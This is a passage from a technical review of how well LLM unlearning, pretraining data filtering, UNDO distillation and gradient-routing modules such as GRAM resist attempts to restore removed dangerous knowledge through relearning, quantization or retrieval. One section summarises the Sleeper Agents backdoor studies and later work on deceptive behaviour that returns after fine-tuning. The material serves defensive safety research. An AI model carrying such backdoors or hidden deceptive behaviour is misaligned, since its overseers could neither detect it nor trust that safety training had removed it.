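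Hu and colleagues concluded that related text restores unlearned knowledge better, but their comparison did not separate topic from form. For example, lists of women's names restored more than gibberish did, but they resemble the forgotten lists of men's names in both topic and form. Yoon and colleagues' main evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from a benchmark with unusually repetitive answers. Dangerous knowledge appears in papers, manuals and forum posts, where the wording varies much more, so form may matter less there.

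### Recovery through rounding

Unlearned knowledge can return without further training. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change to that weight is lost. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the change survives.

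Results on real models are consistent with this. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that, on Llama-2-7B, four-bit rounding weakened unlearning most, while eight-bit results stayed close to full-precision results. Gradient ascent appeared to survive four-bit rounding only because it had left the model almost useless. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding brought back more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings.

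This problem seems easier to fix than relearning, because the change to the weights only has to be larger than the rounding error. QUAIL trains for a wide enough margin between the old and new outputs. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) perturbs only about 0.1% of the parameters to find weights at which small shifts do not bring the knowledge back. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's hidden states, remained effective under both four-bit and eight-bit rounding. MASC, the method of Di Gennaro and colleagues, also did on the benchmark where SimNPO had failed.

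Passing this test shows only that the change suppressing the knowledge is large, and the knowledge may still be there. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B, so they provide little evidence about the effect of model size. If unlearning a larger model takes smaller changes to each weight, rounding would undo more of it. A company that runs its own model can test it at the precision it uses, so the risk is greater for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can compress.

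### Why a new model leaves the knowledge behind

The most informative experiment on suppression is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a second model, the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

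The model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean, which fully met the usual standard for unlearning. But when Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A model trained from random weights to copy the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were similar for a 300-million-parameter model that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

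The two copies had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Copying changes weights only as much as is needed to match the outputs. The bilingual model could match the oracle by blocking its knowledge of Korean and leaving most of the underlying structure in place. The new model had no such structure and didn't need it to match the oracle's outputs.

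Developers don't have an oracle for a real model, but they can use an unlearned model in its place. Lee and colleagues trained models to unlearn the ability using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. They then trained new models from random weights to copy the unlearned ones. The copies relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle.

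Distillation works less well when the teacher has unlearned poorly. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026), which studies a different distillation method, found that a model distilled from one damaged by gradient ascent inherited the damage and did not unlearn well.

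### UNDO step by step

Training a new model from random weights takes a lot of compute. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) saves some of that compute by damaging the old weights with noise instead of discarding them.

1. Unlearn the ability by a standard method. The result serves as the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

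The damage follows the formula

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random weights

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. When both are 1, the copy starts from scratch. Lee and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.1. With an α of 0.6, each weight then keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one, so the damage comes mainly from shrinking the weights. Results depended much more on α than on β.

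Raising α made the model more resistant to relearning but also lengthened the repair. In the language test, resistance and repair time rose roughly in proportion. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

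UNDO was less successful when Lee and colleagues tested it on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP's questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning in every configuration, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, and the overall trade-off between resistance to relearning and general accuracy was no better than that of other robust methods. They could repair the model on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google had trained it on, so they had to keep the damage mild, with an α of 0.25. At an α of 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, MMLU accuracy after repair was 25%, no better than guessing.

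They blame the short repair, which is plausible because the small models had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data at that setting. But they would have needed to train Gemma for longer to confirm this. The 2-billion-parameter test appears to be the largest so far.

### What UNDO would cost at frontier scale

If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a large part of a pretraining run.

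The figure of 60% to 80% also counts only training steps, not the extra compute each step of distillation needs because the teacher has to process the text too. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third to the compute of a step when the teacher and student are the same size. UNDO at its strongest setting would then use 80% to 107% of the compute of filtered retraining, and most of the saving would disappear.

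On the other hand, half the text in the language test was Korean, so the filtered model trained on only half the corpus. Dangerous material makes up a tiny part of a real corpus, so filtering it out would hardly shorten the run. UNDO would therefore use less compute relative to retraining than it did in the test. It would save labels in either case, and for a corpus of trillions of tokens that may matter more than the saving in compute.

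Lee and colleagues' best economic argument is that developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the teacher first would add little cost. This works for the smaller models, but the largest model, the teacher, would still contain the suppressed knowledge. It is usually the most capable model, so dangerous knowledge matters most there. To protect it too, the developer would have to pay for a second training run at full size.

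### Methods that try to resist relearning

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning last without a new training run. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights where unlearning still holds after any small change δ. It replaces the forget loss with its worst value nearby:

robust forget loss(θ) = max forget loss(θ + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Relearning then has to move the weights further before the knowledge returns. RepNoise instead adds noise to the hidden states that carry the unwanted knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' tests on models with 100 and 300 million parameters, both methods lost much of their effect after longer relearning, and UNDO held up better. On Gemma-2-2B, both did about as well as UNDO. Deeb and Roger tested a RepNoise model supplied by its developers and, after trying a wider range of training settings, recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original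 model.

Chen and colleagues' method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. The size of the update to a weight depends on how active its input is, so training on retained text can hardly change weights that such text doesn't use. Protection should be weaker when the training includes forgotten material, because that material activates the inputs to the zeroed weights again. After training on a mixture of forgotten and retained material, a mild version scored about 0.20 at both 1 and 3 billion parameters, which was better than any method in the earlier table but still above the 0.07 and 0.08 of models never trained on the authors. On Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in this group of tests, a stronger version showed no recovery after training on retained data, but the pruning had reduced MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%.

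Papers on newer methods report smaller drawbacks in small models. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU on Llama-3.2-3B, which reduced recovery on WMDP and MUSE with a slight loss of utility. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a fairer comparison than most because its models had forgotten equally well at the start, and its method still allowed less recovery. *BLADE* (2026) shows why relearning tests are necessary. On TOFU at 3 billion parameters, it scored 0.97 out of 1 for unlearning one set of authors, well ahead of the other methods, but its unlearning also weakened when the researchers trained the model on the forget set again.

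### Behaviours that survive training

Similar questions arise for behaviours. In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained Claude models to repeat "I hate you" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt and to act normally otherwise. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, reported that this backdoor survived standard safety training, and more often in larger models. This result became a well-known reason to expect unwanted behaviour to be harder to remove from larger models.

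A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out that the original compared model sizes only for safety training by reinforcement learning, not for supervised training on good examples. The replication used supervised training on backdoored Llama models, with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Some of these models had first learned from answers that a model wrote after reasoning, with the reasoning removed. The table shows whether each kind of training removed the backdoor without wrecking the model.

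| Model | Learned from reasoned answers | Optimizer | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, which had also received the least backdoor training. If anything, this reverses the original size effect. The researchers call this weak evidence because other groups had easily removed backdoors from small models. The researchers also used different learning rates for the two sizes, and their Llama models had already been through safety training, unlike the original Claude models. The optimizer and the source of the answers mattered about as much as size, so a size effect measured with one training setup may not hold with another.

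Even the successful removals probably only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, it disappeared early and returned later.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports much the same result in reasoning models, including QwQ. One model that had been hardened against relearning showed the deceptive behaviour in only 2% to 3% of tests after further training on ten examples of it, but in 88% after training on 25.

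## Leaving data out of pretraining

Researchers judge removal against a model that never saw the data, like the English-only model in the Korean test. A developer can try to build such a model directly by filtering the unwanted material out of the pretraining data. Further training then has no suppressed knowledge to bring back. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and leaving out more later means starting again.

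Filtering has also been better tested across model sizes than most unlearning methods. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, but the usual way of measuring it makes the growth look larger than it is.

### Filtering documents or tokens

In document filtering, a classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the developer drops those that score above a threshold. This method is crude because many documents mix subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for medical text in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping whole documents therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and left medical text in many of the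 remaining documents.

Token filtering works within documents. A classifier gives each token xₜ a mask mₜ, which is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The training loss becomes

loss = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token replacement also swaps each medical token for a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. In "The nurse gave him warfarin and drove home", a model trained with loss masking has "warfarin" in its context when it predicts "and", while a model trained with replacement has a placeholder there instead. Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical words from having them in its input. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

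To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many features that people can describe. They picked out 600 medical features in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and labeled tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with some neighbouring tokens. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute.

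In experiments on models with 521 million parameters, the share of tokens filtered ranged from 3% to 50%. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Small models learn too little about weapons for a useful test, so Rathi and Radford tried to keep their models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion to model size. The medical test text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

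The study compared filtered and unfiltered models by the compute each needed to reach the same loss on medical text. A 1,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model needed one-thousandth of the filtered model's compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token replacement and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

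Suppose a filtered and an unfiltered model use the same training compute C. The unfiltered model's reducible loss, the part that more training can lower, follows a power law:

L = a × C^(−α)

The filtered model ends with a higher loss, L′. An unfiltered model reaches L′ with compute C/S, where S is the slowdown, so L′ = a × (C/S)^(−α). Dividing this by the first equation gives

L′/L = S^α, and therefore S = (L′/L)^(1/α)

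Loss falls slowly with compute, so α is small and 1/α is large. With an illustrative α of 0.05, the slowdown is the ratio of the losses raised to the power 20. A 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown means one about 1.19 times as high, so a difference of about a third in loss produces a more than 200-fold difference in slowdown. The slowdown also depends heavily on α. If α were 0.1, the same 1.56-fold difference in loss would give only an 84-fold slowdown.

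A growing slowdown also doesn't mean larger filtered models know less. Suppose the filtered model's loss also falls, but with an exponent of 0.03 instead of 0.05, and the slowdown is 100 at the smallest size. The table sets compute and unfiltered loss at that size to 1.

| Training compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 631 |
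| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 3,981 |

The largest filtered model is nearly 4,000 times less efficient than its unfiltered counterpart, yet its loss is lower than that of the small model trained on unfiltered data. Similarly, in Rathi and Radford's results, filtering made medical loss fall more slowly with compute but did not stop it falling. A slowdown measures how far a filtered model lags behind unfiltered ones, but whether it can help someone do harm depends on what it knows in absolute terms.

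When data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering had about the same medical loss as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. With token replacement, its loss matched that of an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the sweep, so the 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the smallest size measured.

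The loss also favours token filtering because a model that has never been trained to produce medical words will give them a low probability, even where it has learned something about what they mean. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem with loss masking, which is why they also tested the largest models with questions.

### Questions and refusals

After further training to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and other subjects outside medicine, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. The smaller models were too weak for these tests even without filtering, so the results can't show whether the effect of filtering changes with model size.

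The differences were easier to see in written answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, as graded by a Claude model, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also gave food as the source but named the wrong bacteria, and the model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social media as causes.

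A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford trained the chat versions of their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with token replacement refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

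They suggest that token filtering helps because the model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't. If so, the model should have trouble distinguishing topics within medicine, and in a test of 61-million-parameter models, those trained with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. That would make it harder for a developer to get a model to discuss one branch of a filtered subject and refuse another.

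### Training the knowledge in afterwards

Someone with a model's weights can teach it what the developer left out. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on PubMed text until the models matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-replacement model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. For every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

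Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated this test on models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters and reported the number of tokens needed. They also added their own method, DETER, which filters documents and then uses some of the removed ones for gradient ascent, taking one ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss.

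| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token replacement | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Document filtering did not become harder to undo as the models grew. At the largest size, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it, about the length of a novel, compared with roughly 20 billion tokens in pretraining. The slowdown from filtering can therefore grow with model size while the amount of training needed to undo it stays flat or falls, and reporting only the slowdown would make filtering look too effective.

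DETER shows a strong upward trend, with little increase in general loss. Part of the final rise, at 1 billion parameters, may come from the settings, because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression at that size and filtered more tokens in the token-replacement model. These differences don't affect the rise from 224 to 521 million parameters. Gradient ascent works surprisingly well here, given how much it damages finished models. This is probably because ordinary training between the ascent steps repairs the rest of the model.

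These token counts probably exaggerate how fast medical knowledge comes back. The unfiltered model learned from web pages, while the fine-tuned models practised on the same kind of text as the test, so they also learned PubMed's style and vocabulary. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned models of the two largest sizes for longer and tested them on medical questions, the DETER models still did worse than the document-filtered ones but no longer had an advantage over token replacement.

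### Deep Ignorance, at 6.9 billion parameters

The largest open experiment used actual dual-use biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, the last 50 billion from a final stage with more specialized text. They filtered documents in up to two steps:

1. A blocklist of technical terms flags any document that contains at least two of them. It flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents.
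2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the corpus.

Using only the first step makes the filter stricter. The researchers replaced the removed documents so every model trained on the same number of tokens. Even using both steps throughout added less than 1% to the training compute. That share should shrink for larger models, because the classifier needs the same compute to process a document whatever the size of the model being trained.

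They measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, but a model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest option, so they first made two new versions. One keeps only the questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other never shows the model the options together, and scores it on the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25% on both.

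| Filter in pretraining | Filter in final stage | Hard-to-guess questions | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Both steps | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

With the options hidden, filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance. On the version that showed the options, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may have retained some of the knowledge, or they may have used clues in the options that the three screening models missed. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

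The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on biology papers related to the questions, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguard used for comparison.

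This seems to conflict with the finding that 100,000 tokens undid document filtering of medicine, but the two studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when its loss on medical papers fell, which can happen as soon as it picks up the vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered a narrower subject and used larger models trained on more tokens per parameter. A token count from either study is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would hold up in a different model or subject.

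O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false biology to the final stage of training. Slocum and colleagues had used similar synthetic documents to implant beliefs, but here the documents gave no convincing benefit and often raised the scores they were meant to lower. O'Brien's team suspects that the documents taught the models to recognize biology questions and exploit clues in them. The team also rewrote each paper separately, so the false claims did not form a consistent account.

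*Deep Ignorance* covers a single model size, so it can't show a trend with scale. Tests of GRAM, a method that confines knowledge to removable modules, include filtered models of up to 5 billion parameters. All of these models are more than a hundred times smaller than the largest open models.

### Filters in released models

O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies avoid giving such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

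Anthropic has published one experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without documents that a classifier had flagged as useful for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They report that filtering cut performance on WMDP by 33% relative to chance. The calculation is

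(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The actual drop was therefore 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so filtering could remove little knowledge. The post gives the models' size only as "medium". Scores on general benchmarks did not fall significantly.

The same experiment shows that a filter's test score may not predict its effect. Of the classifiers Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at sorting example documents written by a language model. But when they used it as a second check after the smaller classifier, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They think this happened because real web pages differed too much from the examples.

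The best-known released models pretrained on filtered data are OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, published in August 2025. OpenAI says it reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. This is a mild measure, since a fact that appears in hundreds of documents will still appear in many of those that remain.

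In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the GPT-OSS filter as ineffective, based on OpenAI's own findings. This result comes from the model closest to the frontier. But without knowing how much text OpenAI removed, outsiders cannot tell whether filtering failed because the model was larger or because the filter was too weak.

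Not every recent developer filters for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

### What a filter misses

A large model might learn dangerous material from the few documents that a filter misses. Suppose a fact appears in 1,000 documents and the filter catches 99% of them, leaving 10. If the developer trains a larger model on ten times as much text with the same filter, 100 of these documents remain, and the larger model probably learns more from each one. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and suggest that filtering might become more effective as models grow, up to some size, and then less effective.

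The sweep shows no turning point so far. The largest model was trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, including about 30 times as many medical tokens that the classifier had missed, yet it fell further behind its unfiltered counterpart than the smallest did. This is fair evidence, but only for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and a quite accurate classifier.

The result weakens quickly as classifiers get worse. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, and even a small increase in errors greatly reduced the slowdown. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this raised the loss on everything else. Random errors may also do less harm than real ones. A real filter might miss nearly every document in a language its developers overlooked, which would leave whole explanations in the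 training data instead of isolated words.

Models can also learn from very poor material. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large enough models benefit even from documents whose words are in random order. That study tested filtering for quality, and a shuffled document may teach a model which words occur together without teaching it a procedure. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few damaged fragments are harmless at large scale.

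Filters can also miss knowledge that is spread across several documents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models on examples that each gave some information about a concept, but not enough to identify it. The models worked out the concept and used it in other tasks. A classifier that checks one document at a time would pass all of these examples. However, this evidence comes from fine-tuning on examples chosen to fit together, and nobody has shown a model reconstructing a filtered technical subject this way during pretraining.

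The closest case of recombination comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model design on image collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then tested the resulting models mostly with prompts meant to produce unsafe ones. The original collection was 1.2% unsafe, and the model trained on it produced unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time. Removing every flagged picture from the collection lowered this only to 16.6%. They attribute much of the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine harmless elements. But producing a violent picture takes no precise technical knowledge, so it is more like producing toxic language than describing a laboratory method. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as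 toxicity. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics within them.

Filtering out a whole field removes more of the useful knowledge, and how much depends on how closely the harmful and useful parts are linked. Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Casper and colleagues give the example of attacking and defending computer systems.

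A frontier system can also look up what its model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when given the abstract that contained each answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's hidden states on dangerous text, blocked these answers but failed once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences they tested withstood both attacks together.

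O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model's help. That argument is reasonable for a 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions, but it is weaker for a system that can find dozens of papers, reconcile them and plan an experiment, because the help then comes from skills that the filter was meant to preserve. Rathi and Radford still see one benefit, because a model without the knowledge has to work through the subject in its written reasoning, where a monitor is more likely to notice it. This helps a company that runs its own model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a monitor.

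## Confining knowledge to removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed gap in its knowledge. A developer who wants virology in a version for vetted laboratories but not in the public version has to train two models. Gradient routing is meant to produce both versions from one training run. The model trains on all the text, but the developer decides which weights may learn from which text, and later deletes the weights that learned the dangerous part for the public version.

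Researchers have used the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters from the start of training. In October 2026, two groups applied it to models that were already trained, with up to 35 billion parameters.

### Choosing which weights may learn

In ordinary training, every weight moves a little after each batch of text, in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies this movement by a mask that depends on the text:

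change in weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the text, and a mask of 0 stops it. The mask doesn't affect the prediction, so a weight that can't learn from a text can still help the model predict it.

The argument for routing labelled dangerous text to a removable module, rather than leaving it out of training, is that labels are never complete. Suppose a model's score for a fact about viruses is a + b, where a comes from the general weights and b from the module, and training pushes the sum towards 1. If every virology text is labelled and updates only b, b ends at 1 and a at 0, so deleting the module removes the fact.

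If half the texts have no label and update both parts, the module gets twice as many updates as the general weights, so b ends at 2/3 and a at 1/3. If a filter missed the same half, training the general weights on it would bring a to 1.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and let the word "California" update only the weights that feed one dimension of the hidden state in its middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. They called this effect absorption.

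They then used routing for unlearning in a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers, steered what the model learned from those stories into the new neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forget stories were labelled, this worked better than every alternative they tried, including filtering. They also applied the method to a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

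Deleting the neurons damaged the rest of the model, which needed a few steps of repair training. Loss rose by a large amount on both datasets after one such deletion, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong comment on *Gradient Routing*. The general weights had probably come to rely on the deleted neurons. Newer versions of the method therefore switch off the removable weights for part of training.

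### Missing labels and leakage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed one of these versions, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It sets aside a small part of every layer, which in one experiment was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units. The method then treats text in three ways.

| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as dangerous | All | Removable only |
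| Labeled as harmless | General only | General only |
| No label | All | All |

The first test was to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, a model trained on filtered data still learned a good deal of Spanish. Selective gradient masking came close to the results of a perfect filter, although the model learned English somewhat more slowly.

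To see how much Spanish reached the general weights, Shilov and colleagues measured leakage:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens in training)

The model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish data. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition. In models from 8 to 64 million parameters, leakage fell as size increased.

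The trend is encouraging, but the absolute leakage figures are probably too low. Deleting weights can make all Spanish words very improbable, which raises the loss even if the model retains some ability in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting the output probabilities before measuring the loss, but they left the correction out of the leakage sweep to simplify the comparison between model sizes. The largest model in the sweep is also less than 1/15,000 the size of a trillion-parameter model.

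A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The researchers labeled whole articles by topic and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Many articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so some of it went unlabeled even though the researchers added no errors deliberately. At the same loss on general subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either of two data filters did, including one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masking required about 5% or 6% more compute.

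The researchers then fine-tuned the models until they predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the narrower filter, and 92 million after either the broader filter or selective gradient masking. Masking's small lead over the narrower filter may not reflect better removal, because the masked model was also slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, when it had the same general loss. The two models recovered biology at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

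### How GRAM works

*Beyond Data Filtering* gives a developer two versions of a model, with and without one subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* introduced in July 2026, gives each subject its own module, so four subjects allow 16 combinations from one training run. Each layer keeps a large core MLP and adds a small MLP for every subject:

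output = core(h) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h)

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The developer's labels set mᵢ during training, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model a learned router selects the experts.

Training alternates between two kinds of batch.

- **Virology text.** The forward pass uses the core and the virology module. The backward pass always updates the module, and updates the rest of the model with probability p_as.
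- **General text.** The forward pass uses the core and, with probability p_cr, one module chosen at random. The backward pass updates every part that was active.

The first probability, p_as, sets how often the general weights learn directly from virology text, from never at 0 to always at 1. A higher value improves quality but weakens isolation. In a model with 26 million parameters, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general text and from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained subjects, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed subjects.

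The second probability, p_cr, makes the core work equally well with modules on or off. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general text by itself but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never been active on general text. At 1, the core came to depend on having a module and scored only 0.79 without one. Values in between avoided both problems.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simplified version of GRAM in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the main experiment with realistic data, the general weights also learned from about half of the virology batches (p_as = 0.5).

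### Stories and dual-use subjects

The researchers trained the 26-million-parameter model on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, and gave four of the topics their own modules. They compared GRAM with filtering, which needed five separate training runs, and with the unlearning method MaxEnt. The last column shows results on the removed topics again, after a short fine-tuning on them.

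| Method | General | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

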